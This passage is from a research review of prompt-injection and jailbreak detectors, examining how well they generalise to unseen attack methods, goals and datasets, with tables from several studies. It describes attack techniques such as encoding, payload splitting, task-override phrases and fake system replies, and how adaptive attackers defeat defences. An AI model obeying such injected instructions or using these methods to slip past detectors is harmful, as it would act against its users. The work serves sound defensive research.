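Two rules fit these data perfectly. One flags a text if its instruction is harmful, and the other if its instruction is harmful or encoded. They differ only on harmless encoded text, which the data don't include.

An additive score does not resolve the disagreement. Let the score be *c* + *hH* + *eE*, where *H* is 1 if the instruction is harmful, *E* is 1 if it is encoded, and the detector flags any text that scores above zero. To fit the three filled squares, the detector needs

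*c* < 0, *c* + *h* > 0 and *c* + *h* + *e* > 0

The score in the empty square is *c* + *e*. With *c* = −1 and *h* = 2, setting *e* to 0 gives that square a score of −1, so the text passes. Setting *e* to 2 gives it a score of 1, so the detector flags it. Both settings classify every training example correctly.

The earlier arithmetic calculated the missing pair's score from exact scores, but a label of malicious or harmless fixes only which side of the threshold a score should fall on. This is also why separate labels for each property matter so much to Mahajan and colleagues. Training a classifier to report both whether a text is encoded and whether its instruction is harmful encourages it to keep the two properties separate.

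A detector that cannot decode the text cannot choose between the two rules. Encoded harmful and harmless instructions look alike to it, so it must treat them alike. Because every encoded example in its training data is an attack, training pushes it to flag them all. Adding more encoded attacks only strengthens the association. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) found that adding 24 disguised attacks to the training data cut correct judgements of harmless encoded prompts from 92.0% to 9.3%.

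A detector can therefore do poorly on an unseen combination by blocking harmless text, even if it misses no attacks. How much this matters depends on the application. Customers rarely send encoded messages to a shop's chatbot, but a coding assistant often reads encoded data. Translation can cause the same problem. If all the foreign-language examples in the training data are attacks, the detector may learn to block harmless text in those languages.

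Urgency, flattery and fake system notices usually leave the attacker's goal readable, so the objection still largely holds for these methods. PIAtlas calls the methods that hide the goal obfuscation. They are rare in benchmarks but common in the competition with working defences, so attackers seem to turn to them when they face a detector.

Some goals are hard for a detector to score even when they are stated openly. Zhang and colleagues write that the target of such an attack is "often unpredictable and has no clear scope". One example is an injection that makes a recruitment system recommend a particular applicant. Recommending an applicant is acceptable in a reference letter, so a detector cannot give that goal a high score every time it appears. If the number of possible goals is unlimited, the sum of goals and methods is also unlimited.

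Whether an instruction is an attack can also depend on what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks an assistant either to answer a supplier's email or to pay the supplier's invoice, and the supplier's message contains an instruction either to reply or to pay. The assistant should follow the instruction if it matches the user's request and ignore it otherwise. A detector that adds one score for the request to another for the instruction cannot classify all four cases correctly. The two mismatched cases use the same four scores as the two matched cases, so each pair has the same total. The mismatched cases therefore cannot both score above the detection threshold while the matched cases both score below it.

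A detector could add a separate term for each pairing of request and instruction, but it would then need examples of each pairing, and the number of pairings is again the number of requests multiplied by the number of instructions. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) formalises this limit for a task in which the context determines which of two features matters. A model with terms for pairs can handle two features it has never seen together, but only if it has already seen each of them in that context. Many detectors are in a worse position because they read only the suspicious text, not the user's request.

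### What attackers do on the live web

The remaining premise is that attackers can easily move to combinations the training examples don't cover. If they were already doing so on a large scale, injections on public websites should be highly varied.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 crawl of the public web, for 3,963 phrases that suggest a prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Reviewers checked the 31,206 matches, discarded tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed such phrases, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

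The injections were highly repetitive. The researchers grouped those with similar wording into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. Another 144 appeared only once. A few deployments dominate these counts. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the study, and another was on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

The table lists the six goals the researchers identified and four of the eight techniques they looked for. Task override means telling the model to drop its task for another, and jailbreak framing means using language meant to suspend the model's restrictions. An injection can have several goals and use several techniques.

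| Goal | Injections | Task override | Jailbreak framing | Output constraints | Authority pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | >99% | 46% | 14% | 6% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | >99% | 61% | 28% | 10% |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 98% | 37% | 2% | 19% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 100% | 61% | 56% | 64% |
| Manipulate reputations | 1,521 | >99% | 21% | <1% | 20% |
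| Steal data | 13 | 11 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 | None |

Goals and techniques combine freely. Of the 48 possible pairings of six goals and eight techniques, 43 occur at least once, and four of the five missing pairings involve data theft, which has only 13 examples. But nearly all the injections rely on task override, whatever their goal. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections on the web vary more in intent than in form, and suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by focusing on the most common templates.

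Nearly every match contained an order to disregard earlier instructions partly because many of the 3,963 search phrases were variations on that order. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed injections that are implicit, obfuscated, not in English, or of a new kind that fits no known pattern. They also could not detect pages that show an injection only to AI agents, or instructions inside images. Obfuscated injections do appear on the web, according to a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the researchers cite. The 95% figure therefore applies to injections that are easy to find with a list of English phrases.

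Most of the people who planted these injections were probably not trying to get past a detector either. Site operators put 78.4% of them on their own pages, often to keep scrapers away from their content or to expose automated visitors. The researchers gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in four formats, with instructions to summarise the page, and the models obeyed the injection in only 81 of 5,200 runs. Yet about 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

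The study is good evidence that many injections on the web are crude and repetitive, and a detector trained on the common templates might catch most of them. But it offers little evidence of what attackers can do when a detector stops them. The email-assistant competition is better evidence of this, because its participants had defences to beat and combined more classes of method than benchmark attacks do. In adaptive testing, researchers with considerable resources tailored their attacks to each of twelve published defences and defeated most of them.

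Attackers can switch to a new combination, but doing so may not be cheap. The combination has to get past the detector and still work on the model behind it, and most attempts in the public competitions failed. But software can make thousands of attempts for very little money. The relevant comparison is between the attacker's cost of finding one attack that works and the developer's cost of finding and covering it.

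### What each premise predicts

To test whether combinations are the problem, an experiment should keep every goal and method in the training data and withhold only certain pairings. Withholding a whole method is a harder test, and a detector that fails it may still do well on new combinations of familiar goals and methods. Both tests should also include harmless text in the same forms as the attacks, or a detector could pass by flagging everything that looks unusual.

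The premises make predictions that experiments could check:

- If combinations multiply in a way that matters, new pairings of known goals and methods should work on real models about as often as familiar ones. If most of them fail, the number of combinations greatly exaggerates the threat.
- If training data holds only a small fraction of the combinations, labelling existing datasets by goal and method should reveal many gaps among the attacks that work. Gaps among attacks that do not work would be harmless.
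- If detectors do poorly on unseen combinations, detection should drop when researchers withhold a pairing, or false alarms should rise on harmless text of the same form. The sum-based objection predicts little loss when the method leaves the goal legible and a large one when it hides the goal.
- If attackers can move cheaply, they should need few attempts to find a working attack that the detector misses, and should need no more after developers retrain it on their earlier successes. A cost that climbs with each round would suggest that developers can keep up.

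Researchers could also test the conclusion directly by lengthening the lists of goals and methods and measuring how many training examples a detector needs to maintain the same detection and false-positive rates. If that number grows with the product of the lists' lengths, the critics are right about the cause of the problem. If it grows with their sum, combinations alone will not defeat the detector, although a new method still might.

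## Detecting attack methods that were left out of training

Researchers can simulate a new attack method by removing every example of a known method from a detector's training data and then testing the detector on that method. This test is harder than withholding a single combination of goal and method. So if detectors usually passed it, the critics' third premise, that detectors do poorly on unseen combinations, would be hard to defend.

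### Three withheld methods

Akhi ran a controlled test of this kind with 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. Nearly two-thirds of the prompts imitate an application that receives a task, such as summarising, followed by a short document in quotation marks. Akhi built these prompts from 12 task templates and 48 documents, and inserted an instruction either inside the document or after it.

The label depends on the instruction's purpose, not its position. An order to reveal the system prompt is malicious whether it appears inside the document or after it. A note asking a colleague to correct a due date is harmless inside the document, and a request for a brief reply is harmless after it. A detector that labeled every instruction inside the document malicious and every one after it harmless would be right only 54.4% of the time. Akhi also used words such as "ignore" and "override" in harmless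 prompts, so those words would be a poor guide too.

Akhi trained a DeBERTa classifier on 4,212 of the prompts and tested it on the other 1,229. Three attack methods appear only in the test set. Obfuscation encodes or scrambles the instruction, payload splitting divides it between two variables for the model to join, and multilingual attacks write it in a language other than English. The test set also uses new documents and new wording for the instructions.

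Accuracy averaged 75.5% over three training runs, while a detector that flagged everything would have scored 66.0%. When Akhi instead tested the same kind of classifier on a random tenth of the training prompts, it scored 100%. That test was easy because 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a prompt the classifier had trained on.

The detector caught every attack that used a method it had seen in training, so new documents and new wording do not explain the drop. The table comes from a repeat of the experiment, in which accuracy was 75.3%.

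| Test prompts | Number | Method or form in training? | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | | | |
| Obfuscation | 300 | No | 18.2% |
| Payload splitting | 180 | No | 88.1% |
| Multilingual | 8 | No | 75.0% |
| Instruction inside the document | 190 | Yes | 100% |
| Instruction after the document | 133 | Yes | 100% |
| **Harmless prompts** | | | |
| Instruction to a human reader, inside the document | 161 | Yes | 78.5% |
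| Refinement of the task, after the document | 161 | Yes | 100% |
| Factual questions | 68 | Yes | 100% |
| Questions containing attack vocabulary | 20 | Yes | 100% |
| Multilingual | 8 | No | 100% |

A method left out of training can still be easy to detect. The classifier caught most of the payload-splitting attacks without having trained on any, and about nine in ten of its misses were obfuscated attacks. The overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of withheld methods, and would have been much higher if Akhi had withheld only payload splitting. The false alarms were all instructions to human readers and made up about 8% of the harmless prompts, which is too many for most applications.

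The exact figures probably won't carry over to real attacks, because the prompts come from a few templates and accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs. Akhi also tested the detector on 116 prompts from deepset's public dataset, which contains human-written examples. It passed all 56 legitimate prompts but caught only 22.2% of the 60 injections. deepset's own detector, trained on other prompts from that dataset, caught 98.3%. Sixty injections are too few for a precise estimate, but the large gap suggests that a detector can handle new wording within one dataset and still fail on attacks from another.

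### Methods that leave the instruction readable

Payload splitting and obfuscation probably gave such different results because a split instruction is still in ordinary language, while an encoded one is unintelligible to a small classifier. If so, detectors should generalise well between methods that leave the instruction readable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, found that detectors can catch attack methods left out of training. For their training data, they took 18,891 passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. They left 40% of the passages clean and inserted an ordinary instruction at the start, middle or end of the rest. This was the only attack they trained on, with no disguise and no attempt to persuade the model.

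They then tested the detectors on instructions written for phishing, advertising and propaganda. Some of the test attacks were plain, and others used one of four additions:

- an order to forget earlier instructions
- a run of blank lines or tabs before the new instruction
- a fake reply that makes the user's task look finished
- all of these together.

A DeBERTa detector caught at least 99.5% of every kind of attack in new SQuAD passages. In passages from another collection, TriviaQA, it caught at least 98% of every kind except fake replies placed at the start of the document, of which it caught 92.2%. It also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the clean TriviaQA passages, but none of the clean SQuAD passages.

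The four additions leave the plain attack in place, so a detector that recognises the plain attack can recognise the others. Training still needs to include plain attacks, because a detector that recognises elaborate ones can miss them. One public detector that Chen and colleagues tested caught up to 61% of the attacks that began by cancelling earlier instructions, but almost none of the plain ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the cancelling phrase, which attackers can leave out.

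However, encyclopaedia passages rarely tell the reader to do anything, so a detector could score well in this experiment by flagging every instruction. Akhi's test is more demanding because it includes harmless instructions inside documents, and those caused all the false alarms. Chen and colleagues also found that detectors trained on instructions in only one position did much worse when the instruction was elsewhere, especially if the training position was the start or the end. A detector can therefore miss a familiar attack method because the instruction appears in a different place.

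Probes can generalise even better. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one on attention, the weight that a language model gives to each earlier token as it processes the current one. At the last token of the input, they measured how much attention goes to the developer's instructions and how much to the outside data. For each attention head, one of the many parts of the model that assign these weights, they calculated

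ρ = *S*<sub>ins</sub> / (*S*<sub>ins</sub> + *S*<sub>data</sub> + ε)

where *S*<sub>ins</sub> and *S*<sub>data</sub> are the total weights on the instructions and the data, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An injected instruction competes with the developer's instructions for attention and so changes the ratios. The probe is a logistic regression on the ratios from all the heads.

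The researchers trained a separate probe on each of six injection methods and tested each probe on all six. Every pairing of training and test method gave an AUC of 1.000 in each of four settings. However, the probes trained on one method made less confident predictions than a probe trained on all six, so a threshold chosen for one method may not suit another.

The test was also fairly easy because each method had only three wordings, every attack asked the model to output one of 100 fixed strings, and none of the six methods encoded the instruction. Qin and colleagues show that a signal from inside the model can carry over between methods that leave the instruction readable, but not that it would carry over to methods that encode it.

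A detector may also catch an attack method it has never seen if it recognises the attack's goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers withheld each of four families of attack, all with this goal, from training in turn. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the withheld attacks with no false positives.

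Results for jailbreaks are less encouraging. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used content filter on 100 harmful requests. The filter caught 72% of the requests when they were written in plain language, 50% when a template broke them up, 20% when program code concealed them and 12% when they were encoded. Its developers had trained it mainly on natural language, so these altered forms were unfamiliar as well as hard to read.

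Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but their results may be relevant here. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, they built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 methods. They trained probes on the activations of five language models and, in one experiment, withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn. On methods included in training, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. On withheld methods, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than guessing.

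These probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a text was an attack. A detector should also flag failed attempts, so it does not need to make this harder prediction. Kirch and colleagues give good evidence that jailbreaks succeed for different reasons, but only indirect evidence that detectors miss new jailbreaks.

### How many examples a new method needs

Akhi next tried to improve detection of the withheld methods. More data of the same kind did not help. Accuracy was 76.2% after training on a quarter of the prompts, 72.0% on half and 75.5% on all of them. Larger models did not help consistently either. The smallest of three DeBERTa models had the highest average, 80.4%, but its results varied so much between runs that the ranking is unreliable.

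Adding examples of the missing methods made a much bigger difference. Akhi added 24 attacks to the training data, 15 obfuscated and nine split, and tested the detector on the remaining attacks of both kinds and the 418 harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 48 or 120 attacks instead of 24 did not improve it further.

The detector might have memorised the templates, since the obfuscated attacks combine only six opening phrases with five encodings. To check, Akhi drew the 24 examples from some of the templates and tested on attacks that shared no opening phrase, encoding, connecting phrase or variable names with them. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack. The starting figure is higher here because this test contains fewer attacks for the same number of harmless prompts. Examples in two encodings were enough for the detector to catch attacks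 in the other three.

Researchers had already found that detectors can learn new jailbreaks from very few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started with one successful example each of several jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each, covering a range of harmful requests, and trained a filter on them. The filter cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%, and the success rate of modified versions it had not seen by 93.6%. In one modified version, the attacker switched to Morse code after the filter had trained on other ciphers.

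This weakens the combinatorial argument, because the developers needed only one real example of a method to automatically generate examples that pair it with other goals. Generating them still takes computing time, and someone has to notice the first successful attack.

Yang and colleagues tested a detector that updates itself whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. They gave it ten kinds of jailbreak and updated it on one prompt at a time. The detector needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind. Encoded attacks and attacks translated into Zulu took longer, and the slowest kind took 38 updates.

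How often a developer must do this depends on how fast methods change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combined jailbreaks shared online in 2023 with ordinary chatbot requests from the same period. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

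Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. It fails on a completely new method, because a detector that classifies the new attacks as harmless will add them to its training data with that label. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Their results show how quickly a detector goes out of date when people share and adapt popular jailbreaks, but an attacker trying to beat it could force much faster changes.

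### Harmless text in the same form

Akhi's 96.5% doesn't reflect how often harmless prompts are wrongly flagged when they are encoded or split, because none of the 418 harmless prompts in that test were. Akhi therefore wrote another 200 prompts using encodings and ways of splitting that don't appear in the original dataset. Half contain a malicious instruction and half a harmless one. In the table below, the last row for each method is the average of the two rows above it.

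| | Without the 24 attacks | With the 24 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Obfuscation** | | |
| Malicious prompts flagged | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts passed | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 58% | 53% |
| **Payload splitting** | | |
| Malicious prompts flagged | 96.0% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts passed | 76.7% | 35.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 68% |

The extra examples made the detector worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack. With payload splitting, the detector could tell the two apart fairly well before it was trained on the new examples. They raised detection by four percentage points but removed much of that ability.

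Each percentage for a single kind of prompt comes from only 50 prompts and three training runs, so small differences could be due to chance, but a fall from 92.0% to 9.3% is far too large for that.

Published detectors have the same weakness. Akhi tested two from Protect AI and one from deepset on the new prompts. All three flagged at least 96% of the malicious obfuscated prompts, but they also flagged at least 88% of the harmless ones. On the main test, the better of Protect AI's two detectors had scored 93.6%, well above Akhi's own detector, partly because it caught every obfuscated attack. That test has no harmless encoded text, so a detector that blocks everything encoded scores perfectly on obfuscated attacks.

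The jailbreak studies' tests can't show whether their filters learned to recognise attacks or just to block unusual formats. Peng and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary requests to ChatGPT, and Yang and colleagues checked that their detector still handled plain-language prompts. A detector that updates itself on unfamiliar text has another problem, because a harmless encoded message probably looks as unfamiliar as a malicious one.

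The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples in the same form as the attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, does this for a range of disguises. For instance, it pairs an encoded order to override earlier instructions with a request to decode and display an encoded greeting.

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) give some evidence that matched harmless examples help. They trained a small classifier on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless texts. Some of the harmless texts were synthetic, and the rest came from harmless runs in which AI agents used simulated services such as email and customer databases. In their test, the classifier flagged none of 110 harmless tool responses and caught 99.2% of attacks delivered through four services absent from training.

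Dingeto and Leeney also trained versions of the classifier on two of three attack types and tested each version on the third. Detection rates were between 82% and 89%. The types differ in whether the attacker plants a link, changes a message's recipient or changes its content, so they are closer to goals than to methods. The attacks were also in readable language, so the study shows that a detector can learn to let harmless text through when it resembles attacks, but not that it can do so when it cannot read the text.

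Premise 3 is too strong as a general claim. Detectors often catch unseen methods that leave the instruction readable, and a couple of dozen examples can be enough to train them to flag a method that hides it. However, a developer who adds only attacks may end up blocking everything in that form. Covering a new method therefore also requires harmless examples in the same form, which may be harder to find or generate than the attacks. Even these may not be enough for encoded text if the classifier cannot tell what the messages contain. Akhi leaves testing the addition of harmless encoded and split prompts to future work.

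## Detecting attacks from datasets that were left out of training

A new attack can differ from a detector's training examples in its method, its goal, the kind of document it arrives in and the habits of the people who wrote it. Researchers can test a detector against all these differences at once by leaving an entire dataset out of training.

Each attack dataset has its own combination of goals, methods, formats and sources. Mosscap contains attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and in the version Fomin used, every text includes the same instruction to guard it. LLMail-Inject contains emails that contestants wrote to attack a simulated assistant. InjecAgent hides instructions in the responses that an AI agent gets from its tools, such as a shopping site. Harmless datasets have no attack goals or methods, but they have their own topics, formats and sources.

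Withholding LLMail-Inject therefore removes not only certain pairings of goal and method, but also most of the detector's examples of malicious email and all of its examples of how those contestants wrote. If the detector then fails on LLMail-Inject, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause was a new combination, a new method or just an unfamiliar format. A good score on a withheld dataset is still strong evidence that a detector generalises.

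### Withholding one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a researcher trains a detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this until each dataset has had its turn. With *K* datasets *D*<sub>1</sub> to *D*<sub>*K*</sub>, the result for dataset *i* is

LODO<sub>*i*</sub> = *M*(*f*<sub>−*i*</sub>, *D*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *f*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the detector trained on everything except *D*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *M* is a measure such as accuracy. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used tests of this kind, and Fomin adapted them to malicious prompts. Security companies have started to use the test too. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, include it among ten checks on a detector that they scored on 16 public benchmarks.

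Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Two contain attempts to extract the same password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 datasets to withhold from training one at a time. The detectors were linear probes on four language models. The table compares the probes' AUCs when every dataset appears in both training and test data with their AUCs when the test dataset is left out of training.

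| Model | AUC, same datasets | AUC, dataset withheld | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(Subtracting the AUCs in the last row gives 16.9 points, but Fomin reports 16.5.)

All four probes look nearly perfect on the usual test, but two of them do much worse than the other two on datasets left out of training.

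Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing detectors fall short. This interest is a greater concern for the paper's comparisons with other companies' detectors and with an LLM judge than for the results above, which show a weakness in Fomin's own probes.

A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, because it has no harmless text to rank the attacks against. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 tests and calculated one AUC. Each test used a probe trained on slightly different data, so an attack scored by one probe may rank below a harmless text scored by another, even if both probes rank their own texts well. Part of the gap in AUC may come from these differences in scale. The differences would still be a problem in practice, because a developer has to choose a threshold before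 seeing the new data. The best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 on some withheld datasets to 0.73 on another.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison for each. The figures below are the Llama probe's accuracies at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Contents | Other texts from it in training | Dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless text | 94.5% | 69.1% |
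| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless text | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless text | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless text | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The losses range from about one point to 25, so the average gap doesn't reliably predict the loss on a particular dataset. The Enron emails are harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe lets through. It flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. The number of ways to combine attack goals and methods can't directly explain this increase, because the emails contain no attacks.

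The probe raised few false alarms on other harmless datasets. It passed 99.6% of the texts in Dolly and 98.0% of those in OpenOrca, two collections of ordinary instructions for language models. When one was left out of training, the other remained and probably served as a substitute. Some harmless datasets also share identical texts, which makes the test easier than it should be, but Fomin found no malicious texts shared between datasets.

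The results also depend on the language model behind the probe. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none, although both had trained on the same texts and so had seen the same combinations of goals and methods. A larger model from the same family doesn't necessarily help. A probe on the final layer of Llama-3.3-70B caught 64.8% of the InjecAgent attacks, and one on an earlier layer caught 28.7%.

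*Latent Undertow* (Fomin et al., 2026) later repeated the test with several probe designs on 29 datasets containing 168,440 texts. The choice of withheld dataset affected accuracy far more than the probe design did. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across withheld datasets, compared with about one point across random splits.

### How a dataset gives away the label

Fomin suspected that the probes were learning dataset shortcuts, which are features that reveal which dataset a text came from, not whether it is an attack. In some datasets, such as Mosscap and Enron, every text has the same label, so a probe can label a text correctly just by recognising its source.

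A shortcut can also produce wrong answers on a new dataset. When Enron is left out of training, many of the remaining emails come from LLMail-Inject, which contains only attacks, or from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code. About 95% of the BIPIA texts are malicious. The probe may therefore learn to associate emails with attacks, which would explain why it flagged so many Enron emails. Akhi's detector made a similar mistake when it learned to block encoded text because all its encoded examples were attacks.

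For shortcuts to work, a classifier has to be able to tell the datasets apart. Fomin trained one to identify which of 18 datasets each text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Another classifier, which used the same activations as the main Llama probe, was right 89.1% of the time.

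The fact that a detector could use this information doesn't prove that it does. To look for signs of it, Fomin trained an attack detector on the sparse features, then retrained it without each dataset in turn and watched how the weights changed. If feature *j* has weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> in the full detector and *w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> when dataset *i* is missing, its retention is

*r*<sub>*j*</sub> = min<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w*<sub>*j*</sub>)

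Retention is the smallest fraction of its weight that a feature keeps when any one dataset is left out of training. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 that falls to 1.8 at worst, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, retention is 0.03. One real feature kept about that fraction when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. A negative retention means that the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating harmless text, or the reverse.

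Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were not much more common in attacks than in harmless text. The other six were much more common in attacks, so they would have looked like good evidence of an attack to anyone who did not retrain the detector.

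These percentages depend on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. Low retention shows that a feature depends on a single dataset, but it doesn't prove that the feature is misleading. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly identifies that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is left out.

Fomin then removed the identified shortcuts from the Llama detector and retested it on withheld datasets. The average AUC on datasets with both labels fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

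Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the loss either.

### Seven attempted remedies

If the only problem were that detectors learn to recognise datasets, preventing this should help. Fomin tried seven standard techniques to prevent it, six on Llama and one on Gemma, and measured the change in accuracy on withheld datasets.

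| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Penalise the detector for revealing the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and harmless text | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the activation directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |

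None of them came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not try every setting, so one of them might close more of it with better tuning.

For the last remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that were most useful for identifying the dataset and removed them before training the attack detector. This caused an overall loss of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks, which may be why the problem is hard to fix. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

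A text's form can help a detector spot attacks, because an instruction inside a tool's response is more suspicious than the same instruction typed by the user. But in these datasets, the same formatting also identifies which dataset a text came from.

Developers can instead add more data, but they need to know which data will help. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) ran 50 trials. In each, they started with ten randomly chosen datasets, picked another as the target, and asked which of six candidates would most improve accuracy on the target. The similarity between a candidate's average activations and the target's, an obvious criterion for choosing, had almost no relation to the benefit (a correlation of 0.03).

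LeVi and colleagues did better by asking the language model whether each text was malicious and measuring how the question changed its activations. Of the methods that worked in all 50 trials, the best picked the right dataset 62% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. They chose that method after seeing its results on the same trials, so it would probably do worse on new ones. It also requires sample texts from the target, which a developer won't have before a new kind of attack appears.

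### Withholding whole attack categories

A withheld dataset may closely resemble one in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for instance, are both lists of harmful requests. Fomin therefore also withheld whole categories of data when training the Llama probe.

| Category | Datasets | Accuracy, one dataset withheld | Accuracy, category withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% |
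| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail-Inject | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | Five datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

This lowered overall accuracy by another 2.6 points and AUC by another 2.8. Accuracy fell most on harmful requests, where the two datasets are very similar and training on one had helped the probe classify the other. But those two datasets contain less than 1% of the texts, so they contributed little to the overall drop.

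For indirect injection, it made almost no difference whether the training data included the other two datasets in the category. The probe even did 9.9 points better on LLMail-Inject when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing. Examples that people file under the same kind of attack can therefore be of no use to each other, or even do harm, if they come from very different collections. (The jailbreak result is harder to interpret, because some of the mixed datasets that stayed in training also contain jailbreaks.)

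If detectors learned a general idea of indirect injection from a couple of datasets, training on BIPIA and InjecAgent should have helped them detect the attacks in LLMail-Inject. One possible reason it didn't is that differences in formatting and style outweighed whatever the three datasets have in common. Another is that the category is too broad, so that BIPIA and InjecAgent contain few of the goals and methods found in LLMail-Inject. The first would be a problem with how researchers collected the data, and the second is closer to the combinatorial argument, but this experiment can't distinguish between them.

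### Which detector works best on unfamiliar data

The detectors in these tests were all classifiers built on a language model's activations. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several other types to see whether any transferred reliably. The simplest scored texts by the words and two-word phrases they contained. Another used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. They also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and wrote rules to detect signs such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or fake system messages. Some detectors combined these rules with one of the other types.

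Akinrele and Gowda trained the detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's dataset, then tested them on three datasets from other sources. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless text. An F1 score combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. The table shows the best of their own detectors on each test set.

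| Test set | Prompts | Best macro-F1 | Best detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from HarmBench, ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 768 | DeBERTa, 0.75 | RoBERTa with rules, 45.6% |
| Prompt injections, harmless text with attack vocabulary | 678 | Word counts, 0.81 | DeBERTa, 35.2% |
| Qualifire's attacks and harmless prompts | 3,986 | Embeddings with rules, 0.73 | RoBERTa with rules, 11.8% |

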